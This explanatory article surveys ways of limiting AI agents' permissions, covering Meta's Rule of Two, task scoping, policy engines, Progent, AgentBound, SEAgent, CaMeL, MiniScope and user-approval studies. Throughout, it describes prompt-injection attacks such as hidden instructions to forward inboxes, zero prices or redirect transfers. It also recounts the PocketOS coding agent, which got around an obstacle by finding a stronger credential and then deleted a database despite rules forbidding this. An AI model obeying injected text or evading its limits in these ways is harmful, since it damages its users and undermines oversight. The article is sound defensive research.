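Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule but objected to this label for the pair A and C. Suppose an agent has no confidential data, reads comments from the public and can edit the prices on a shop's website. A comment with hidden instructions could make it set every price to one cent, which would seriously harm the shop even though nobody had stolen any data.

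Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. On this reading, the live website counts as B, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. An agent with only A and C may change things freely only where this can't seriously harm its user's security, such as in a sandbox, an environment isolated from live systems. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

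The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Checking whether an agent can change state is fairly easy, but deciding which systems are sensitive takes judgement, and a developer who overlooks a sensitive system will think the agent complies. Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's own user. One of Meta's examples with A and C is a research assistant that can fill in forms on any website. An attacker who hijacked it might flood other people's websites with spam without exposing any of its user's data. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

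An agent with B and C can do great damage without any attacker, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The coding agent had access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, as does the internal coding agent in Meta's example. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the worst effects of prompt injection and does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. It calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

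### Combining role, task and prohibited combinations

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, combines three kinds of limit. An agent receives a permission only if all three allow it.

A role ceiling sets the most permissions that an agent in a given department can have. In Noyan's invented company, TechCorp, an engineering agent may read the database and a legal agent may not. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. An engineering agent asked to summarise a page in the company's knowledge base gets permission only to read the knowledge base, although its ceiling includes twelve other tools. Finally, fixed rules remove forbidden combinations. At TechCorp, an agent that can read the database may not also send external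 email or make web requests, so the system removes its permission to do either.

Each limit is meant to cover a weakness in another. The ceiling is the same for every task in a department. The classifier distinguishes between tasks, but an attacker who influences the task description can make it grant too much access. Even then, the agent can't exceed its ceiling or receive a forbidden combination. The agent can't argue for more access because it has no part in the decision.

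To test the design, Noyan used language models to write 600 office tasks and label each with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. The first version contained 46 cases in which a realistic task needed something outside its department's ceiling. Revising the company policy and the tasks together reduced these to 3. A real company could find similar gaps when it writes its first ceilings.

Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) measured how much of an agent's exposure each limit removed. It weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions scored 31. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this exposure, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. This suggests that most of the excess comes from permissions that a role may need but a single task does not. In the invented invoice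 policy, too, the largest reduction comes from limiting access by task instead of by job.

However, the classifier also gets credit on this measure for removing permissions that the task needed. The classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. In an ordinary deployment, the agent would fail those tasks or have to ask a person for help. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the classifier.

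Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for letting the system block real work. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to average at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings he tried. A company could instead run the system in a mode that only records which calls it would have blocked. This wouldn't interrupt anyone, but the agent would keep every permission in its ceiling.

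The prohibited combinations performed worst. They added no measurable benefit when the classifier was working, presumably because it seldom granted a prohibited combination. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted exposure in three departments' ceilings but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. These figures come from one author's test on an invented company, with only 100 tasks for the classifier, so they are better evidence of where such a design fails than of how often it would fail elsewhere.

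The system probably blocked these tasks because it checked each complete set of permissions before the task began. An employee may have good reason to ask an agent to look up a figure in the database and email a customer in the same task. A check made in advance can't determine whether the email will contain the figure, or whether the agent will send the email before opening the database. Noyan concludes that rules about combinations need finer permissions and have to operate while the agent is running.

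## How are the limits enforced when the agent acts?

Many owners begin by writing the limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. The invoice agent's prompt might say "never pay an account that isn't on file". This makes a wrong payment less likely but doesn't prevent one, because the model reads the rule as text like any other and nothing checks its proposed payments against the rule. If the model overlooks the rule, or follows a hidden instruction instead, the host sends the wrong payment to the bank as it would a correct one. By Crane's account, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been given written rules against doing so.

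A program outside the model has to block calls that exceed the agent's limits, but a prompt rule can still keep the agent from proposing them.

### A payment at the enforcement point

Suppose the invoice agent proposes a payment of 4,800 euros. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the bank. It gathers the facts the policy refers to, such as whether the invoice is on the approved list and which bank account the accounting software has for the supplier. It then evaluates the policy and allows the call, denies it, or escalates it, holding it until a person decides. It records the call, the decision and the rule behind it so an auditor can later work out what happened.

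The facts used to check an agent's action must come from a source the model can't alter. If the check relies on the model's output to confirm that an invoice is approved, an attacker who manipulates that output can get an unapproved invoice past the check.

The call that runs must also be the one that was approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that reads an invoice and emails it to an approver. A trusted gateway keeps the invoice and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. When the agent proposes the email, the gateway adds the identity of the user and the session, writes out the whole request in a fixed form, and computes a code from it with a secret key. The policy engine's approval is valid only for that code. A separate program, the executor, recomputes the code, checks that the approval is recent and unused,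 and only then retrieves the invoice and sends it. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses to send the email.

In this design, only the executor can reach the email service. An agent with a second route to the service could bypass the check.

A refusal also affects what the agent does next. The PocketOS agent responded to an obstacle by looking for a stronger credential, so a bare error message may lead an agent to look for a way around the limit. Ma and Schmid's executor chooses its reply from fixed templates, which can suggest a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and asking for approval.

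### Policy engines and a rule for the invoice agent

Developers can write these checks into the agent's own code, but they have to change the code whenever the policy changes. A policy engine keeps the rules in separate files. For each call, it receives details of the requester, the action, the object and the circumstances, and returns a decision. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. Two well-known engines are Cedar, which Amazon developed, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source project. Both work with ordinary software as well as agents.

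In Cedar, a rule that lets the invoice agent create payments could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"createPayment",
  resource == Account::"current-account"
)
when {
  context.invoiceApproved &&
  context.amount == context.invoiceAmount &&
  context.payee == context.supplierAccount
};
```

The first part of the rule names the agent, the operation and the company's bank account. The second requires an approved invoice, the right amount and the supplier's account on file. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. If this were the only rule, the agent couldn't change a supplier's details, even though nobody had written a rule forbidding it. This is default deny, the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults. In Open Policy Agent, rule writers get the same behaviour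 by setting the default answer to "false".

However, the rule would allow the agent to pay the same invoice twice, because each payment meets every condition and the engine doesn't take earlier requests into account. To enforce one payment per invoice, or the week's limit of 48,600 euros, the company has to keep a running count elsewhere and supply it with each request.

### Where to put the check

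An enforcement point can be in the agent program, in a gateway between that program and its servers, in the MCP server, or in the service that receives the request, and different calls pass through each one.

| Location | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The user's request, the conversation and every tool the program calls | Other programs that use the same credential; requests from code the agent runs |
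| Gateway | Calls from any agent routed through it | Built-in tools and direct connections |
| MCP server | Calls to its own tools | Calls to other servers; requests sent straight to the service |
| Receiving service | Every request that reaches it, by any route | Calls to other services; a valid request that the user never wanted |

The agent program has the most information about the task, but a customer often can't modify a vendor's program. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers its enforcement software in two forms. Developers can build it into an agent with a few lines of code, or users can route the agent's connections through a proxy, a type of gateway, without changing the agent. The proxy can't restrict tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through it. A gateway for MCP calls would probably also have missed the PocketOS deletion,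 because the agent took a token from a file and sent its request directly to Railway.

A gateway lets one administrator apply the same rules to many agents. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes such a system, which checks permissions at the gateway before any tool runs.

Checks inside MCP servers vary widely. On an Android phone, the operating system controls every app's access to the camera and microphone. MCP has no equivalent, so each server's developer decides what to check, as *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains. Some servers check nothing. Many authorize access once and store the result without recording which agent it was for, so a second agent may be able to use a permission the user gave to the first. Storing the result this way breaks complete mediation, the rule that every access must be checked. Fewer servers ask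 again when the caller changes.

The receiving service is the most dependable place to enforce a firm limit because every request must reach it, but it has the least information about what the user wanted. A company therefore has good reason to check in two places. A narrow credential at the bank would stop a payment above a fixed ceiling even if the agent bypassed the gateway, and a check in the agent program or the gateway could compare each payment with this week's invoices.

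### How AgentDojo measures a defence

Researchers test most of these designs on AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that CAISI also used for its hijacking tests. It has 74 tools across four simulated settings. After each attack test, a program checks the setting for changes, such as whether money has moved. The main measures are the share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without an attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

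In June 2026, Ma and Schmid reported that SecureClaw reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Both measures matter because an agent could prevent every attack by refusing every request.

Small differences between published scores mean little. AgentDojo sometimes checks for particular words in the agent's answer, which can produce false alarms. In a case from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an attacker planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a success. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks and manually corrected a chat test that counted blocked calls as successful.

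A low score may also overstate how well the enforcement point works. If the model ignores the hidden instruction, it never makes the dangerous call, and the check has nothing to block. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, in 609 pairs of tasks and attacks run with Claude Haiku 4.5. This tests the check as if the attacker already controlled the model completely, which is the situation the check is meant to handle.

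### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent compares every call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a pattern that an address must match. Progent first applies the "forbid" rules for that tool, then the "allow" rules. It blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it sends the agent the reason and a request to continue the user's task another way. A rule can instead stop the agent or refer the call to the user.

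In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. By this point the policy allows the agent to read the 20 latest messages and to post on Slack, but only to the user. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

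Nobody could have written that policy in full beforehand, because the agent learned from Alice's email which tools it needed. Progent has a language model draft the rules and revise them as the agent works, which creates an obvious risk, since the hidden instruction might persuade that model to allow email as well. Progent therefore checks each revision mathematically. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed revision, the revision takes effect automatically only if

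A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. Limiting Slack posts to one recipient passes this test, but adding an email tool fails it and requires approval. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be met, compares the two policies, so persuasive text does not influence the result.

Shi and colleagues ran the main test on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that completion of ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, because the agent could continue its task after Progent blocked the attacker's call. These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might.

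Such a check has fewer attacks to stop with newer models. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. The researchers also tried attacks adapted to the defence, including instructions aimed at the model that revises the policy and an automated search for effective wording, but these raised the success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defence, and CAISI's experience with purpose-built attacks suggests waiting for outsiders to test it.

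On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped these attacks too.

Checking a tool call against the rules does not require a language model, but keeping the rules up to date does. Progent queries a model once before the task, then after each tool call to check whether the rules might need to change, and once more if so. An administrator could avoid most of these queries for the invoice agent by using fixed rules, since its task is much the same every week.

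The design guarantees only that the agent stays within its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the protection depends on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so an attacker could make the agent give the clerk false information about an invoice without triggering any rule.

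### AgentBound: permissions for MCP servers

A check on tool calls is reliable only if the server does what its tool's name suggests. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Google Maps server that offers an ordinary tool for looking up places, but whose code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. The agent's call looks harmless, and the damage happens inside the server. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine with all of the user's permissions, so a malicious one can also read private files.

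AgentBound limits the server instead of the agent. Like an Android app, each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions within those categories, such as access to one folder or one web address. A language model can draft the manifest from the server's code, and developers accepted 17 of the 21 drafts they judged.

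AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access to the rest of the machine. AgentBound makes only the approved folders visible, read-only where appropriate, and a firewall blocks every network address that isn't on the list. The server's code needs no changes.

Suppose an agent uses one server to read source code and another to fetch documentation from a website. An attacker alters a tool's description to instruct the agent to empty each file after reading it and send the contents to an outside address. Even if the agent obeys, the first server can't write to the source code and the second can't reach the attacker's address.

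Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on malicious and vulnerable servers rather than on AgentDojo, and didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent still completed. The container blocked nine attacks, including those from the altered Google Maps server and a server that tried to steal login keys. It stopped every attack that tried to use files, commands or network addresses beyond those approved.

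The containers couldn't stop attacks that stayed within a server's permissions. One server only provided the time, but its description instructed the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a second server. The second server already had permission to make transfers, so the attack needed no extra access. Attackers could also still exploit a flaw in another server's database queries, because that server needed its database to work. For the invoice agent, a container could ensure that the payments server contacts only the bank, but it couldn't detect a fraudulent payment.

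The delay is small. The researchers found that servers took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer to start, and each later operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. A company that installs servers from public collections gains a good deal of protection in return, provided that it checks payments and messages elsewhere.

### SEAgent: labels and paths between tools

Progent's rules and AgentBound's containers mostly allow or block an action regardless of what led to it. Tests of MCP-style agents in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) confirmed that permissions for single calls miss sensitive content that the agent sends to an approved destination. The enforcement point can catch this only if it has information about where the content came from.

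Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose mandatory access control for this purpose. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and their programs can't override, unlike ordinary file permissions, which a file's owner can change. Their system, SEAgent, gives each tool five labels:

- whether it acts on local, external or physical things;
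- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- how sensitive the operation is;
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered;
- whether its output is personal.

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases, with arrows showing how information passes between them. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks the agent from sending an email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

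The graph also covers agents that work together. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a text message containing an instruction to have a second agent uninstall an app. The second agent is trustworthy and has permission to remove apps, making it a confused deputy. SEAgent can still trace the request back through the first agent and block the removal.

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues reported that SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.1% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. They measured task completion on the 214 tasks of another benchmark, API-Bank. On tasks with one tool, SEAgent made 74.7% of calls correctly, compared with 70.3% for an unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, it made 71.3% correctly, compared with 79.3%. It wrongly blocked two tasks. In separate tests with several agents, checking the rules took less than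 six milliseconds on average.

The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to the invoice agent. Its mailbox is an external source with unfiltered content, and releasing a payment is a highly sensitive operation, so SEAgent's rule would block any payment after the agent reads an email in the same task. The same rule caused both false alarms on API-Bank, where the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also remove the protection. The labels apply to whole tools and don't change while the agent runs, so an administrator can't mark one email as safe and the next as suspicious.

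Splitting the job in two, as under Meta's Rule of Two, would also help here, because SEAgent starts a new graph for each request and restores old connections only when the agent recalls earlier results.

SEAgent also departs from default deny by allowing any call that matches no rule. Its rules can require it to ask the user, who can then allow a pattern permanently, so the control is less mandatory than the name suggests. A company could add a default-deny engine for individual calls and use SEAgent's paths to catch harmful sequences among the calls that engine allows.

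### CaMeL: following the data

Information-flow control labels pieces of data instead of whole tools, and the labels stay with the data as a program copies or combines it. The best-known example for agents is CaMeL, which researchers led by Google DeepMind published in 2025. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL adds to ordinary permissions by checking where an email's contents and the recipient's address came from before the email goes out.

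*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. CaMeL uses two language models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts particular facts from untrusted content, such as emails, but it can't call tools or give instructions to the first. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.

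Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at three o'clock. The plan has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Have the second model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send the message to that address.

An attacker who has written in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the first model never reads the messages. But the attacker can make the second model return the wrong address in the second step. The interpreter attaches two labels to the address, one for its source and one for who may read it. Before the third step, a policy checks these labels and can block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

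*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that the policies are essential. When it tested CaMeL on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the first model wrote a plan to carry out whatever tool calls the file requested. An attacker who controlled the file then controlled the agent, despite the separation between the two models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

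CaMeL did better in its original 2025 evaluation, solving 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. The two evaluations used different models and settings, so CaMeL hasn't necessarily become worse, but a buyer shouldn't rely on the earlier score.

Attackers can also try to disguise where data came from. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues tested attacks that pass off an outsider's data as trusted data instead of adding instructions. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences for agents, compared with less than 1% for injected instructions. They conclude that a defence has to separate trusted from untrusted data even within a single result, for example by separating an email's sender field from its body.

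Strict policies can block legitimate tasks that need untrusted data for a sensitive action. Ji and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who asks an agent to let her daughter in, using an identity number from a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message, and CaMeL follows the correct plan but passes on the attacker's number. A policy that rejected numbers from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from letting the daughter in, because the request gave no other source for her number.

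CaMeL can also waste work because it checks each policy only when the agent reaches the relevant tool call. A plan that breaks a rule in its last step fails only after the agent has done all the earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension examines the whole plan before the first call. It converts the program into a map of every order in which its steps could run, then searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the first model, which can revise the plan. Checking the whole plan also allows rules about the task as a whole, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Because the map simplifies loops, the extension sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't check values that the agent receives only while running, so CaMeL still has to check each call as the agent reaches it.

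Strict policies suit the invoice agent because it can take the amount and account number it needs to pay an approved invoice from the accounting software. A policy that blocks any payment whose amount or account number came from an email would therefore stop few legitimate payments. It would stop payments to a new supplier, whose account number exists only in the email until somebody at the company verifies it and adds it to the records.

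## Who decides what an agent may do, and how well do they decide?

An enforcement point can hold the invoice agent to a policy, but someone has to write the policy first. To apply least privilege, the writer must know what the task needs. Limiting "pay this week's approved invoices" to three tools and twelve payments required knowing how the company pays its suppliers. Most requests are written in ordinary language and don't include such knowledge, and the agent chooses its steps later.

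An administrator can set the agent's permissions before it starts, or the user can set them while it works. Software can derive a policy for each task. The agent can also restrain itself by choosing a weaker tool when a stronger one is available.

### Administrators who write fixed roles

An auditor can read a fixed role, and the agent's access doesn't depend on how somebody worded a request. But the role has to cover everything the job might involve, so role ceilings alone left most of the exposure in place in Noyan's test.

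In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested two fixed policies on an agent that handled files and email. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 of its 20 tasks, which included backing up important files by email. Prohibiting every change reduced this to zero because every task required writing something. Under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy didn't stop inappropriate actions such as following instructions in an inbox message to forward confidential emails.

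The company that builds a module also acts as an administrator when it decides which permissions to request. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT and Claude connectors with those their tools needed, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It only let users read emails, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting them. Claude's Gmail connector requested nothing extra, but Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional permission to modify and delete files. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since.

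The easiest way to set an agent's permissions is to copy an employee's role, but this is usually a poor choice. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a Washington conference in October 2026 that agents should get minimal privileges of their own. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said, according to MeriTalk (2026).

### Users who approve requests

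One way to fill the gaps in a role is to ask the user, who knows what the request meant. This approach was used first on phones. Felt and colleagues studied Android permissions in 2011, and in 2012 they examined how well users noticed and understood them. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite this research when they warn that people may grant too much access in order to use an app, and that constant requests for confirmation tire them.

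Agents can ask for permission far more often than apps do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The reports all describe failures, so they can't show how often a user's review prevented one.

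Better permission prompts would help, but most products don't have them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line, and that some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions by quietly widening the agent's access.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of involving users. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

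One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had flagged as doubtful. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
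| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 did so automatically. The difference from the group that approved everything was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-review group was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

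The result for model review is also discouraging. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions for every participant, and people still approved 46% of them. Better detection could not have lowered that figure, because the model missed none of the actions.

Fatigue doesn't explain these results well, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most actions. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes is far fewer than the hundreds that lead people to switch prompts off, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as many real travellers might. The decision by 17 out of 23 people to let the agent read private messages is harder to excuse.

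*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust. A product that learned preferences from past clicks could therefore make a permission permanent when the user had granted it only because they were tired or rushed. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. An agent that is denied one route usually looks for another, which is useful if the user objected to opening a particular file, but not if they objected to the goal itself.

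### The dispute over constant human involvement

At the October conference, US officials disagreed about human oversight of agents. Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contractor support. MeriTalk reports that he preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

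Rojas is more convincing if "in the loop" means approving every call. Yan's participants did that and still let through about 40% of the unrequested actions. But his alternative depends on the restrictions, because monitoring may reveal a fraudulent payment only after the money has gone. Phogat's rule is more workable if it applies to a few consequential decisions. The accounts clerk could check twelve payments a week against the invoices, but would soon stop reading the requests if the agent also asked before every search of the supplier records.

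### MiniScope: calculating the smallest permission

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM, calculates which permissions to request but leaves the final decision to the user. It works in five steps, starting from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack publish.

1. From each service's documentation, it lists the operations that each scope permits.
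2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If every operation that scope A permits is also available under scope B, then A goes below B.
3. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, counting those the user has already granted.
5. The user decides on any new scope: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow.

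A checker then compares every call with the granted scopes. The agent holds only a session token, and MiniScope adds the user's real credential after a call passes the check, so the agent can't use the credential to bypass the checker.

Choosing the scopes is harder than it sounds, because one operation may be available under several. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of operations that v permits. The solver minimises

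Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. Suppose a plan needs two operations. Scope P permits one of them and three others, scope Q permits the second and three more, and scope R permits both plus four others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives P and Q, which together permit eight operations. The solver chooses R, which permits six.

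Counting operations is a crude measure of danger because it rates a scope that allows two kinds of deletion as less dangerous than one that allows ten kinds of reading. The count also doesn't reflect how many objects a scope covers. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's scope for reading events in general permits fewer operations than its scope for reading only public events, so the solver could treat the general scope as the narrower permission. Developers can substitute another measure, but someone then has to decide how much worse a deletion is than a read.

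When the researchers gave language models the same plans and documentation and asked them to choose the scopes, the leading commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. Most of the commercial models' errors gave the agent too much access. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

The effect on users is less certain because the evaluation involved no real people. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and effort, but did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped.

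MiniScope also calculates the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may be more than the user's task needs. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope works out the smallest permission that covers it, which is full access to Gmail. The attack fails only if the user notices that the permission request is odd and refuses it, and a user who has already granted full access won't see a request.

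### Policies written by a model

A model can write a policy from the request itself, before the agent makes a plan. Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google built Conseca to do this. The developer first marks some information as trusted, such as the user's name, the date and the addresses of colleagues. A model reads the request, this trusted information, the tool documentation and a few sample policies. It then writes rules for each tool and gives each rule a reason that a person can check. An ordinary program enforces the rules.

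Suppose Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent emails about work. Conseca's policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also prohibits deletion, with the explanation that this task doesn't involve deleting anything. An email with instructions to empty the mailbox can't change these rules, because the policy model never reads it.

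With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the loose fixed policy. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails.

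False denials explain the two missing tasks. Conseca sometimes blocked steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary to it, and the agent couldn't find another way. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and a newer one might recover more easily. The authors call these results preliminary.

AgentSandbox, proposed by Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, limits the data an agent can reach. It separates a persistent agent, which knows the user's profile, from a temporary agent created for each task. A filter gives the temporary agent only the personal data it needs, so an agent booking a flight never receives the user's social security number. A firewall with fixed rules checks the temporary agent's messages to and from outside services, and the agent is discarded when the task ends.

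AgentSandbox sets its data-sharing policy through written instructions to its models. After each round, it scores the result for task success and privacy, then adjusts the instructions. This saves the user from writing rules, but part of the protection then depends on a model following those instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They compared it with a filter that has a model choose the necessary tools before the task begins, and with a detector that stops the agent when it flags a possible injection. The figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

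| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Injection detector | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The detector's false alarms would make most owners switch it off. The tool filter removes whole tools, including some the agent turns out to need. AgentSandbox avoided most of this loss on average. But in the banking setting, which is closest to the invoice agent's work, task completion under attack fell from 78.5% to 67.4%, and about one attack in 18 still succeeded. The main comparison also used only one style of attack, which nobody had tailored to AgentSandbox.

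### Causal gating: showing a tool only when the task reaches it

A tool may be necessary for a task but dangerous to offer too early. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which recalculates at every step which tools the agent can see. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the tool can run, what running it makes true, how risky it is, and which facts authorise its use.

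The gate searches for the best chain of tools from the current situation to the goal. It gives each chain a score, where lower is better:

score = Σ cost + λ · Σ risk

Each tool has a fixed penalty of 1 and a risk score of 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if it does something irreversible or visible to outsiders. The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps the gate will accept to avoid risk. The gate shows the agent only the next tool in the best chain. If that tool is risky and the facts needed to authorise it are missing, the gate instead shows a tool that can establish one of those facts. If there is none, it stops and calls for a person.

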